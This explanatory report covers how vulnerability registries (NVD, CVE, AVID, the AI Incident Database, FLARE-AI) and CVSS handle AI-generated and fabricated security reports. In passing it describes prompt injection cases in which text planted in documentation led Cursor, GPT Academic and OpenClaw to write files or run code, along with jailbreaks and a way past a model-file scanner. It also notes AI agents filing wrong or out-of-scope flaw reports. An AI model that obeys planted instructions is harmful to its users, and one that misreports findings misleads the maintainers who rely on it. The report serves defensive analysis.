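Berger describes the NVD as a former safety net, whose experts analysed and validated each record until a surge of submissions overwhelmed them in February 2024. NIST describes enrichment more modestly, as adding details to a record. An analyst has to read the record and its references, identify the products and versions it covers, and answer the CVSS questions. An attentive analyst may notice that something is wrong, but the work doesn't require building the software or running the attack.

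The backlog has made even this reading less common. It had passed 27,000 records by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web, and a federal watchdog said that NIST had wasted money failing to clear it. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. In April 2026, NIST's Harold Booth said, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

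According to SecurityWeek, NIST now enriches three groups of records first: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which NIST aims to enrich within a day; flaws in software that federal agencies use; and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST moved all unenriched records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it does so if it has the staff.

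These priorities reflect how much damage a flaw could do, not whether the flaw exists, so a record that NIST does not enrich is no more likely to be false than one it does. Only the first group depends on evidence from outside the report, because CISA reserves that catalogue for flaws that attackers have used.

A shorter backlog probably wouldn't have stopped the SQLite fakes. By Berger's account, they received severity scores quickly, unlike thousands of older records, and nobody noticed that the functions were missing. Enrichment doesn't include verifying that a flaw exists, and many users don't know that. Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 told IT Pro that plenty of businesses still treat a CVE record and its enrichment as "one reliable source of truth".

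Berger worries most about companies that let AI agents fix reported flaws automatically. An agent that receives a fabricated CVE might search for a function that doesn't exist and then change code that already works. The fear is reasonable, though Berger describes no case of this happening.

### How many reports are valid?

No organisation publishes a validity rate for CVE records as a whole. The best figures come from individual projects that track the reports they receive, and curl has one of the longest public histories. Before the wave of AI-written reports, curl's team confirmed more than 15% of submissions to its bug bounty programme, which paid people for finding flaws. In 2025 the rate fell below 5%, according to Sims's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*. Daniel Stenberg's slides from an October 2026 talk include a typical bad report, whose function, debugging session and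 crash were all made up.

Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, the platform it used to receive them. It returned a month later because GitHub and email had worked less well, but it did not resume payments. By April, Stenberg had written that "the slop situation is not a problem anymore". Curl was receiving more and better reports, and a higher share was confirmed than in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*.

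The figures can't show how much of this was due to the end of the payments, which removed the reason to send in a guess. AI tools improved over the same months, and curl changed its reporting channel twice.

Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the better reports as polished and technically correct but "often wrong about security". A report may identify a real bug that no attacker could use, or repeat what someone else found with the same tool. His team takes hours to days to assess each one. Many participants at the CVE Program's forum also reported more false positives and duplicates, a minority said that reports had recently improved, and several noted that a professional appearance no longer indicates quality.

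Trend Micro, a security company, measured the error rate of machine-found flaws more directly. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, examined over 19,000 open-source projects for MCP servers. These programs use the Model Context Protocol to connect AI models to outside tools such as databases, so here AI was looking for flaws in AI products. The work went in stages:

| Stage | Flaws left |
|---|---|
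| An agent built on Google's Gemini searched the source code | 17,558 |
| The same model reviewed the results with a more critical prompt | just over 15,000 |
| The researchers drew a random sample | 2,287 |
| An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the sample | 438 |
| The researchers checked those 438 by hand | 93 |

About 4% of the sample therefore survived, and nearly four in five of the reports that had passed two rounds of AI review were still wrong or unimportant. The most common fault, in 56% of the 438, was that the agent ignored the context. For example, it would report that an attacker could write to a database when the program already let every user do so. In another 17%, it reported missing authentication, which the researchers had told it to ignore.

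The 4% is a rough figure because nobody checked the 1,849 candidates that the Claude agent rejected, and some of them may be real flaws. Oliveira and Fiser allow for this by assuming that the agent caught between 60% and 100% of the real flaws, but they didn't measure the actual share.

The estimate of about 770 exploitable flaws across all the projects is also miscalculated, because it multiplies the 4% by 19,000 projects when the 4% is a share of reported flaws. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 flaws left after the second stage gives about 610. The 4% also describes raw output from particular models, before anyone decides what to submit, so it doesn't mean that 96% of AI-assisted reports are false. The curl project's experience in 2026 suggests that a careful reporter with a better tool does much better.

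Checking reported flaws costs far more than searching for them. Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in engineers' time, excluding fixes.

### Limits on who may report, and how often

Companies have responded by restricting what they accept. GitHub now requires reporters to validate AI-assisted findings themselves and to supply a working proof of concept that shows a concrete effect on security. It closes reports in categories it has already ruled out, which can damage the sender's standing on HackerOne. These rules shift some of the work of checking back to the reporter, and an honest reporter can meet them.

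Apple limits how many reports a researcher may have open at once. According to Sims, a researcher who reaches the limit must wait 30 days before filing again, though they can ask for a higher limit at any time. The limit delayed a valid report from Bynario, a seven-person security company. Bynario reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025. In 2026 it used ChatGPT to find more than 50 in three weeks, and reached the limit when it tried to report five.

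One of the five, CVE-2026-43760, was in the screen-sharing feature of macOS. A person with permission only to view a Mac's screen could read protected files and then run commands with full control of the machine. Such an exploit could sell for up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple confirmed the cap and said it had since contacted Bynario.

Bynario's trouble shows the weakness of a numerical limit, which treats a reporter with 50 tested flaws the same as one with 50 guesses. AI has made both kinds of reporter more common. A limit still saves reviewers' time, even when reports are very convincing, which may be why Apple chose one.

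Google went furthest when, on 1 October 2026, it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its reward programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. It said the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid but gave no figure. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and is directing researchers to its other programmes until then.

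Such measures can drive away good reporters too. Shubham Shah, a respected security researcher, told Help Net Security that companies now take much longer to review legitimate reports. He said he can't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that don't distinguish him from a reporter with no credibility.

A simple automated check might exclude fewer of them. At the CVE Program's forum, Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool under development that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, so that a maintainer doesn't have to read the report first. Such a check would probably have caught the missing function in CVE-2026-51302. It couldn't do the same for a report about a chatbot's answers, because such a report may not mention any code.

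### A stricter standard for AI companies

The CVE Program is also trying to improve the quality of reports at their source. In April 2026, CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic should play a bigger role in the Program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out terms on which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws that their models find, mostly in other suppliers' software.

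A participating company must provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. It must identify the product by its repository or download, state the affected versions as precisely as it can, and check for duplicates. It should also validate the severity where practical and offer a fix when feasible, unless the supplier doesn't want one. The company shouldn't assign a number if an attack works only in a setup that the supplier doesn't support or that has no real-world relevance.

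The AI company must also notify the supplier before publishing, and it may not assign numbers to flaws in the products of a supplier that is itself a CNA. Other suppliers may choose a CNA of their own. If no other CNA has published a record within 72 hours, the AI company may publish one. Volunteers may not have tested the claim by then, so the company's own validation is especially important.

These demands go well beyond the "reasonable evidence" that the ordinary rules require, and the SQLite advisories would have failed them. But the pilot binds only the companies that join it, so an anonymous account can still submit an untested claim through MITRE's form. The Program also leaves human validation to the company that found the flaw, so a record from the pilot would not show that an independent party had confirmed the flaw.

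The pilot is due to run for six months, after which the CVE Program will review the results and decide whether to continue, change or end it. The Program doesn't appear to have announced participants or published results yet.

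## Which AI flaws do official registries leave out, and who records them?

The CVE List covers faults in AI software but probably leaves out most flaws in a model's output. If a chatbot shows a gender bias, or gives forbidden instructions when someone phrases the request as a story, a CNA is unlikely to assign a CVE number. Other registries accept such flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of models and AI products, the AI Incident Database collects events in which deployed AI systems failed, and at least four more registries overlap with them in scope.

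### Where the CVE boundary runs

The CVE Program does not exclude AI products. Under its rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not decide whether to assign a number solely on the basis of the type of technology, and the Program's examples include AI, machine learning and cloud services. A CNA therefore can't turn down a report about a hosted chatbot just because it is AI or runs on the supplier's machines. It has to consider, as it would for a web browser, whether the weakness has a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a service less available.

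Rule 4.1.6 excludes more AI flaws than its wording suggests. Under the rule, CNAs should not count bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detecting or limiting attacks as a vulnerability. For example, antivirus software is known to miss some malware, so a new virus that evades it doesn't reveal a new vulnerability in the software. The CVE Program's two examples of exceptions are a method that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific fault in how a developer built one.

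Two other CVE rules matter more for AI companies than for most suppliers. CNAs should not assign numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, which excludes models that a company uses only internally. They also must not assign a number to a flaw they don't intend to disclose, unless it is already public or soon will be. A company that quietly fixes its hosted chatbot therefore leaves no CVE record, even if the flaw was serious and would count as a vulnerability under any definition. Flaws fixed this way could outnumber those that the CVE definition excludes, but nobody outside the companies can count them.

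### Jailbreaks, bias and harmful output

The CVE Program's rules for deciding what counts as a vulnerability don't mention jailbreaks, bias or harmful output, so what follows is inference from the general rules.

Most jailbreaks probably fall outside the CVE List because they lack a security impact. Someone who talks a chatbot into writing forbidden text has not gained access to anyone's data or machine. Rule 4.1.6, on inherently imperfect defences, is a weaker reason for leaving jailbreaks out. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and add filters to catch what the training misses, and both sometimes fail. But the rule concerns detecting and limiting attacks on a product, whereas a refusal to explain how to build a weapon protects people elsewhere.

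A jailbreak could arguably still count as a vulnerability, because the Program's definition also covers violations of a security policy, and a developer might regard its content rules as part of its security policy. If the developer then declared a jailbreak to be a vulnerability in its own product, other CNAs should accept that. The argument for counting jailbreaks is also much stronger when the model can act. If the same wording trick makes an AI agent delete a user's files, the attacker has done something they had no right to do, and it shouldn't matter that the agent's refusals are imperfect.

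Bias is a clearer case for exclusion. A model that ranks women's job applications lower may do great harm, but no attacker is involved and nobody's access to data or services has changed. Bias could be included if an attacker caused it by tampering with the model, because CNAs may treat a product modified to become malicious as a vulnerability. Without tampering, wrong medical advice and offensive answers would be excluded too.

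These exclusions are not absolute. The Program uses "should not" to mean "not recommended", and an undecided CNA should still assign a number. CNAs may also recognise new types of vulnerability when technology or attitudes change. One of the Program's examples is unencrypted protocols, which people once considered normal. If a consensus develops around a "vulnerability-like" issue, the Program must consider updating its rules. Jailbreaks could enter the CVE List this way, but that would require agreement on what an AI vulnerability is.

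### Which attacks have CVE numbers?

AVID's *Database* allows a rough check on these inferences, because its entries usually show a CVE number in the title if they have one. On 23 March 2026 it listed 66 consecutively numbered reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections against particular models and assistants. None of them shows a CVE number, and neither do six reports about evading "guardrails" (filters that screen a model's input or output text) from companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

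By contrast, several prompt injections have CVE numbers. In CVE-2025-32018, an attacker could make the coding assistant Cursor write files by planting instructions in documentation that it read. Others affect GPT Academic, a tool for academic work, and OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can connect to messaging services. In both, the planted text could lead to the attacker's code running on the victim's machine. The numbered cases seem to differ from the unnumbered ones in that the attack reached something beyond the conversation.

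These products also have separate numbers, although the underlying weakness is similar. Under the CVE rules, each product gets its own number if the shared functionality can be used securely, and all of them share one number if it can't. So if no program could safely let a language model read a stranger's text, prompt injection should get a single number. The separate numbers suggest that CNAs think each product could have handled the text more safely.

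Picklescan, a program that searches saved AI models for malicious code, shows how the exception for faulty defences can work. No scanner of this kind catches everything, yet CVE-2025-1716 and CVE-2025-1889 both concern ways of getting past picklescan. In the second, a file with an unusual extension escaped the scan. A CNA may have treated this as a specific fault rather than a general limit of scanners. A developer can find and fix such a gap, whereas a jailbreak rarely has such an identifiable cause.

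This comparison is limited because an AVID title may omit a CVE number that exists, and a reporter may never have asked for one. AVID also lists 15 reports of code or command execution in programming tools, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, with no CVE number in the title. Most of these look like ordinary security flaws. Some may have received numbers elsewhere, or the suppliers may have considered the behaviour intended. But the CVE List may also be missing some flaws that qualify under its own rules.

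### How AVID defines a vulnerability

AVID, a project of the American non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, defines vulnerabilities much more broadly than the CVE Program does. According to AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, AI vulnerabilities include unintentional failures, such as demographic bias, poor-quality datasets and models whose answers change greatly after a small change in the input. Under this definition, a flaw can be a vulnerability even if no attacker could gain anything from it.

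The database has separate entries for reports, which record one occurrence of a failure with the evidence for it, and vulnerabilities, which are recurring failures that several reports may illustrate. AVID uses AVID-2022-V001, a vulnerability entry about gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, as an example. The report AVID-2022-R0001 supports it with measurements of how the model completed sentences. A second researcher who found the same bias with another dataset could add a report under the same vulnerability, and readers would see that two tests agreed.

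The documentation names a second report for this model, AVID-2022-R0002, but AVID's own list links that report to a different model, xlm-roberta-base. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats the example and its mistake. The error is harmless, but it is another case of a description being repeated without anyone checking the record.

AVID sorts reports into four types, in order of how much quantitative evidence they contain:

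- An *issue* is a qualitative evaluation of one sample or a handful.
- An *advisory* is a qualitative evaluation based on multiple incidents.
- A *measurement* comes with data and a metric, such as the share of prompts that got past a model's refusals.
- A *detection* is a measurement that crosses a threshold or passes a statistical test and so counts as critical.

The types describe the kind of evidence, not whether anyone has confirmed it, so a reporter could still call an invented table of results a measurement. This makes them different from the formal confidence scales that intelligence analysts and others use.

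People can report a failure to AVID through a form or propose an entry directly through its GitHub repository. The AVID team reviews reports sent through the form and fits them into the database. AVID doesn't require the reviewer to repeat the test, and the reviewer might not be able to if the test involved a paid service or a model that has since changed.

### The March 2026 rebuild

In March 2026 AVID narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, which Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* includes language models, the tools for building with them, and finished applications and agents. Older entries on topics such as self-driving cars remain as "legacy" records. The release also greatly enlarged the list by adding 277 reports from published CVE records, automated tests of models, jailbreaks from Mozilla's 0DIN programme, and failures reported by companies such as the cloud security firm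 Wiz.

AVID also paused adding vulnerability entries, after listing 39, and now records all new submissions as reports. Majumdar says it paused because the community has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is, and that AVID wants to work with others on a standard definition.

This choice is defensible, because a report of what a model did remains useful however people eventually classify it. But vulnerability entries connected separate reports of the same failure. Without them, a developer who finds several reports of jailbreaks that disguise the request with odd spelling or spacing has to work out alone whether they show one weakness or several. If AVID waits for others to agree, and the CVE Program waits for a consensus before changing its rules, the question of how to classify these failures could stay open for a long time.

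The rebuild also let users classify the same report under several schemes. AVID had previously sorted everything under security, ethics or performance. A security team can now use CVSS scores or the attack techniques catalogued in MITRE ATLAS, and an organisation can add its own scheme.

### One AVID record, field by field

Majumdar gives AVID-2026-R0018, on GPT Academic, as an example of the system-level failures that AVID now wants to record. The first four entries in the table below appear in AVID's list. The last two are inferred from the title and from the options in AVID's *Auxiliary classes*, which describes the format used before the rebuild.

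| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AVID-2026-R0018 |
| Description | Prompt injection leading to remote code execution in GPT Academic's "manim" plugin (CVE-2024-10954) |
| Report type | Advisory |
| Date reported | 20 March 2025 |
| Class of problem | Probably "CVE Entry"; the other options are an AI Incident Database incident, an ATLAS case study, a language model evaluation or undefined |
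| Affected artifact | GPT Academic, specifically the plugin |

The date is about a year older than the AVID number, so it is probably the date of the CVE record rather than the day someone at AVID examined the claim. The type is also questionable, because an advisory should rest on multiple incidents, while a CVE record describes a weakness and doesn't require any. All 93 of AVID's 2026 reports with a CVE number are advisories, so AVID seems to have chosen the type by source instead of assessing the evidence in each case.

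To find out whether the GPT Academic flaw is real, a reader should therefore check the CVE record and its references. AVID's entry helps people find the flaw among other AI failures but doesn't independently confirm it.

### Imported records and automated scans

By 23 March 2026, AVID listed 707 reports numbered 2026, compared with 33 from all earlier years. A count of the titles shows where they came from:

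| Source shown or suggested by the title | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the tool garak | 511 | 72% |
| Records with a CVE number | 93 | 13% |
| Tests with Inspect Evals | 7 | 1% |
| Other reports, including jailbreaks | 96 | 14% |

Garak is an open-source program that sends a model batches of test prompts, called probes, and checks the answers. According to garak's *Reporting hits*, the program can automatically turn its results into AVID reports. The 511 reports come from tests of six models, with 88 reports each for five of them and 71 for the sixth. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how unsafe these models are, since other models may have fewer reports only because nobody scanned them.

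The titles also omit the result. One title, for example, shows only that garak tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a probe for bullying, so a reader has to open the record to find out whether the model produced any. None of the 707 reports is a detection, the type that AVID reserves for results that cross a critical threshold. That could mean that no model crossed a threshold or that nobody set one.

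Automated tests have an advantage over most individual claims because anyone can rerun the same probe. Anyone can also download all six models, including gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3n-E4B-it, so another tester can check exactly the same model.

The CVE imports look less carefully checked. Four have no description beyond the word "Vulnerability" and the CVE number. Two OpenClaw entries, for CVE-2026-27009 and CVE-2026-27485, have identical titles, so either one flaw received two numbers or AVID attached the wrong description to one of them. Another import, CVE-2025-21396, concerns Microsoft accounts, and nothing in its title suggests that it involves AI.

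People helped select the CVE records. Many came from a digest of AI security news by the company Mileva, and others from a list devoted to OpenClaw, which accounts for at least 33 of the 93. But choosing a record for its relevance to AI does not test its claim. Majumdar describes how AVID collects and formats outside records, but doesn't mention anyone repeating the test or checking whether a CNA has since disputed or rejected the original record.

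AVID has also introduced an AI tool that turns a web page into a complete report, because early submitters found the long form tedious. The tool will save honest reporters time, but it could also turn an invented advisory, like those about SQLite, into a record with every field filled in, which would give AVID's reviewers fewer clues that something was wrong.

### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database records events that have happened. If a warehouse robot injures workers, the event belongs in that database even if nobody knows which part of the robot's software was at fault. AVID instead records failures that someone might reproduce, and describes its contents as case studies and reports of failures in deployed AI systems.

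Like AVID's original design, the AI Incident Database has two levels, with one or more reports attached to each incident. This lets editors create an entry for an uncertain claim without first deciding who is right. For example, if a newspaper blames an algorithm for an accident and the company blames an employee, both accounts can appear under one incident.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the database's form requires only seven of its 19 fields and lets submitters remain anonymous. They also found that it accepts reports of hazards and vulnerabilities, so a submitter may not need to show that harm has occurred. It was the only system in the comparison that had guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

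AVID's format has a category for incidents imported from the AI Incident Database, and 17 of its older vulnerability entries appear to belong to it. Some of their titles qualify the claims they report. One is "Kronos Scheduling Algorithm Allegedly Caused Financial Issues for Starbucks Employees", and in another, the Israeli tax authority "reportedly" refused to explain a fine that an algorithm had calculated. The title "Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona" has no such qualification.

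If AVID copied these titles unchanged, the qualifying words were attached to contestable claims about cause or conduct, while the pedestrian's death was stated as a fact. That is sensible, but "allegedly" can cover anything from one angry post to a detailed investigation, so readers still need to read the attached reports to judge how strong the evidence is.

An entry in this database can also document an incident well without confirming the vulnerability behind it. Suppose several newspapers report that a chatbot gave a customer someone else's address. Their reports may be good evidence that the customer saw the address but still leave it unclear whether the model leaked it or the company's software fetched the wrong file.

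### Other registries and what they ask for

Four other AI registries overlap with AVID and the AI Incident Database. AIAAIC keeps a repository of incidents involving AI and automation. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI systems and includes case studies. 0DIN is Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. The table shows what Longpre and colleagues found about these registries' reporting forms and those of two general security bodies.

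| Registry or body | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | 13–19 |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 9 | 10 |
| OECD monitor | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | 29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents | 15 | 53 |
| 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and previously reported incidents | 9 | 10 |
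| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 |

The OECD monitor is an official registry because an international public body runs it, and it accepts hazards and incidents that the CVE List would leave out. Biased or harmful output can therefore be officially recorded without a CVE number. Companies can scan their installed software for flaws with CVE numbers, whereas incident entries mainly help researchers and policymakers learn what has gone wrong.

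MITRE ATLAS has the most detailed form, with 53 fields, which suits case studies that explain an attack stage by stage. According to AVID, ATLAS concentrates on intentional attacks, so an accidental failure such as a biased hiring tool would fit poorly. Longpre and colleagues, however, list its scope as all incidents. Sixteen of AVID's older vulnerability entries look like ATLAS case studies, including one on using prompt injection to run code in an application called MathGPT.

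0DIN's form is short, but jailbreak reports that probably came from it show fairly strong evidence on AVID's scale. Of the 66 jailbreak and prompt injection reports in AVID's list, 54 are measurements, so they should come with data and a metric. The other 12 rest on one or a few samples. Nine of the 12 concern the image generator DALL-E 3 or the video generator Sora. Outputs from these tools may be harder to score automatically than text, though AVID doesn't give a reason for the difference.

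AIAAIC's form requires nine of its ten fields, while the OECD monitor requires seven of 29 but covers 21 kinds of information, more than any other form in the comparison. Requiring fewer fields makes a flaw easier to report but leaves more work for whoever checks it. Requiring many fields doesn't guarantee good evidence, because someone could complete all 53 fields for an attack that never worked, just as the SQLite advisories included line numbers and function names for flaws that didn't exist.

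### The FLARE-AI survey

The variety of forms makes it harder to report a flaw that affects several companies. A researcher who finds a string of characters that gets chatbots from three companies to answer requests they would normally refuse may have to fill in a form for each company, and perhaps two more for CERT/CC and AVID, all with different questions. If the researcher gives up after the first form, the other companies may never hear about the flaw.

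Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, eight of them in the table above and four run by AI companies. OpenAI's form on the platform Bugcrowd was the shortest, with seven fields, and MITRE ATLAS's was the longest. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and the rest came from bodies such as CERT/CC, CISA, incident databases and bug bounty platforms.

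Only three of the 12 systems, those of Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, let reporters remain anonymous. Nine allowed public disclosure, though few forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public, which matters for deciding when to publish. Eight, including those run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, coordinated with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

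The experts who report flaws asked for a short, simple form, which conflicted with the recipients' request for enough detail to act on. Many AI researchers also didn't know about the existing channels, so some flaws probably go unreported regardless of how long the form is.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form that came out of this work, FLARE-AI, tries to satisfy both groups by changing its questions according to the answers. It accepts any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident, and begins with three yes-or-no questions:

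1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. A researcher who found the string that works on three chatbots would answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The form would then include questions about how an attacker might use the string, but not about people who had already suffered harm.

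The researcher next names the affected products. Based on these, FLARE-AI shows the relevant company policies and suggests where to send the report. The form has up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory, and it produces a file that other organisations' software can read. The researcher can just download the file, without giving a name, or choose recipients from dozens of companies, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy.

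This design would remove the need for repeated forms, but it doesn't test the claim. It could send a fabricated transcript to three companies and two databases as easily as a real one. If both databases published it, a reader might mistake the two copies for separate findings. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks proper access controls.

FLARE-AI is open to the public, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. It connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for handling vulnerability reports. CERT/CC staff review the reports and contact the affected companies if they think it is warranted. They can also issue CVE numbers, but they have to follow the CVE Program's rules, so a report of a biased model is unlikely to get a number this way. The reporter could still use the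 same form to send it to an incident database.

It is unclear how many people use the form, and Carnegie Mellon University gives no figures for reports received or flaws fixed. During development, security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. Their complaints led to changes that helped make the form easier to complete, such as adding an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether the form leads people to report more flaws or helps companies deal with them faster.

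## How can the evidence behind a report be graded?

Analysts grade the evidence behind a report by rating how confident they are that the flaw exists as described. This rating is separate from severity, which is how bad the flaw would be. An anonymous rumour that a chatbot shows strangers each other's conversations describes a severe flaw but deserves little confidence. A bug that crashes a program only for the user who triggers it is minor, but anyone can confirm it by repeating the steps.

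Most public scores measure severity alone. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, tells scorers to assume that an attacker has already found the flaw and to score a reasonable worst case. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* warns that CVSS does not measure risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. A security team also needs to judge how strong the evidence is, because that affects what it should do first. It should fix a severe, confirmed flaw or protect its systems against it, but when a severe claim is doubtful, the first job is usually to test it.

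### Report Confidence in CVSS

CVSS had a confidence rating from the start. The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, produced the original system, and the council's *Common Vulnerability Scoring Final Report* (2004) includes a metric called Report Confidence. In versions 2 and 3.1, it was one of three optional "temporal" metrics, which cover things that change after publication. The other two cover whether attack code exists and whether a fix exists. The scorer chooses a level for each metric, and the formula multiplies the base score by the numbers assigned to those levels.

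CERT/CC's *Report Confidence* gives the definitions from both versions, summarised here with their multipliers:

| CVSS version | Level | Multiplier | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unconfirmed | 0.90 | There is one unconfirmed source, or several reports conflict |
| 2 | Uncorroborated | 0.95 | There are several unofficial sources, perhaps with conflicting details |
| 2 | Confirmed | 1.00 | The supplier has acknowledged the flaw, or something else has settled the matter, such as a working public exploit |
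| 3.1 | Unknown | 0.92 | People report harmful effects, but the cause is unknown or the reports differ |
| 3.1 | Reasonable | 0.96 | Significant details are public and at least one effect is verifiable, but the cause is uncertain or the source code unavailable |
| 3.1 | Confirmed | 1.00 | Detailed reports exist or reproduction is possible, and either the source code is available for checking or the supplier has confirmed the flaw |

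Version 2 grades a report mostly by who is making the claim, while version 3.1 grades it by how well people understand the flaw. Under version 2, a scorer might have mistaken five databases that copied the same claim for several sources and raised the level to "Uncorroborated". Copies make no difference under version 3.1, because they don't explain what causes the flaw.

Version 3.1 has its own weakness, because a flaw can qualify as "Confirmed" if the source code is available to check, even if nobody has checked it. The invented SQLite flaws came with detailed reports about public code, so a hurried scorer could have marked them "Confirmed".

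Both versions also let the scorer leave the metric undefined, which has the same effect as "Confirmed". A scorer who doesn't know whether a flaw exists can therefore leave the field blank and get the same score as one who has the supplier's written acknowledgement.

### A doubtful report that stays critical

Suppose a flaw has a base score of 9.8 under version 3.1, and the scorer sets Report Confidence to "Unknown" but leaves the other temporal metrics undefined. The formula is:

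Temporal score = Roundup (base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence)

The two undefined metrics each count as 1, so the calculation is 9.8 × 1 × 1 × 0.92 = 9.016. CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, which gives 9.1. Scores of 9.0 or higher are "critical", the highest severity rating, so the report keeps that rating even though the scorer chose the lowest confidence level. The table shows how the result changes with other inputs.

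| Base score | Report Confidence | Exploit code | Before rounding | Final score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | Confirmed or undefined | Undefined | 9.800 | 9.8 | Critical |
| 9.8 | Reasonable | Undefined | 9.408 | 9.5 | Critical |
| 9.8 | Unknown | Undefined | 9.016 | 9.1 | Critical |
| 9.6 | Unknown | Undefined | 8.832 | 8.9 | High |
| 9.8 | Unknown | None available (0.91) | 8.205 | 8.3 | High |

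A lack of exploit code multiplies the score by 0.91, which lowers it slightly more than the 0.92 for doubt about whether the flaw exists at all. This is odd if one reads the multiplier as a measure of belief, because a flaw can be dangerous without exploit code but not if it doesn't exist.

But FIRST intended Report Confidence to adjust urgency, so 0.92 should not be read as a probability. A team that gave a claim a one-in-ten chance of being true might reasonably deal with it after a confirmed flaw that scores 5.0, but no Report Confidence setting would produce that order. FIRST says the metric also reflects how much technical knowledge would-be attackers have, so a detailed write-up raises the score both because it is easier to believe and because it teaches attackers more. The metric has no level for disproved claims, which shouldn't have a severity score at all.

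Readers can still see the scorer's doubt in the CVSS vector, a line of abbreviations that lists every choice behind the score. In a version 3.1 vector, "RC:U" means the scorer rated report confidence as "Unknown". VulDB uses this field when it isn't certain that a vulnerability exists. The doubt is visible only if the publisher includes the temporal metrics, and many don't. The NVD and product maintainers typically publish only base scores.

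### Why version 4.0 dropped the metric

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) lists Report Confidence as "retired". The only reason it gives is a remark in brackets, "usually C", where C stands for "Confirmed". Finite State's *All You Need Is Exploit Maturity* gives the same reason, explaining that scorers almost always chose the same value, so the metric added little information. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* describes the remaining threat metrics as simplified and clarified.

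Removing a field that hardly ever varies is reasonable, but the rare exceptions were the records for which readers most needed it. FIRST also doesn't say whether the value was "usually C" because somebody had confirmed most of the flaws or because scorers picked "Confirmed" without thinking. FIRST made this decision in 2023, before maintainers had to deal with large numbers of convincing machine-written reports, so the case for a confidence field is stronger now.

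The surviving threat metric, Exploit Maturity, can't replace it. That metric measures how far attack code has developed, and a report can include attack code that doesn't work, as the SQLite advisories did. However, version 4.0 has an Extensions Framework that lets an industry define extra metrics alongside the official ones. FIRST mentions privacy and the car industry as possible areas of use. An AI registry could use the framework to add a confidence metric without altering the severity score.

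### CERT/CC's credibility test

CERT/CC treats credibility as a yes-or-no question. This question is part of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method in which an analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions and follows a decision tree to an action. As a coordinator, CERT/CC uses SSVC to prioritise incoming reports and decide whether to publish, so a report's credibility affects how much work CERT/CC puts into it.

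Under CERT/CC's *Report Credibility*, an analyst may treat a report as credible if the supplier confirms the vulnerability, or if an analyst who works for neither the supplier nor the reporter does. Without either confirmation, the analyst presumes that the report is credible and then looks for reasons to change that view. CERT/CC prefers to do some extra work on a bad report than to turn away a real one. The main signs, grouped by subject, are:

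| Subject | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Affected product | Specific about what is affected | Vague about products or versions, such as "all routers" |
| Reproduction | Enough detail, with steps or a proof of concept | Too little detail, a video in place of a description, or mostly raw output from a tool |
| Attack | Describes a scenario | No evident scenario, or conditions that are unclear or extremely rare |
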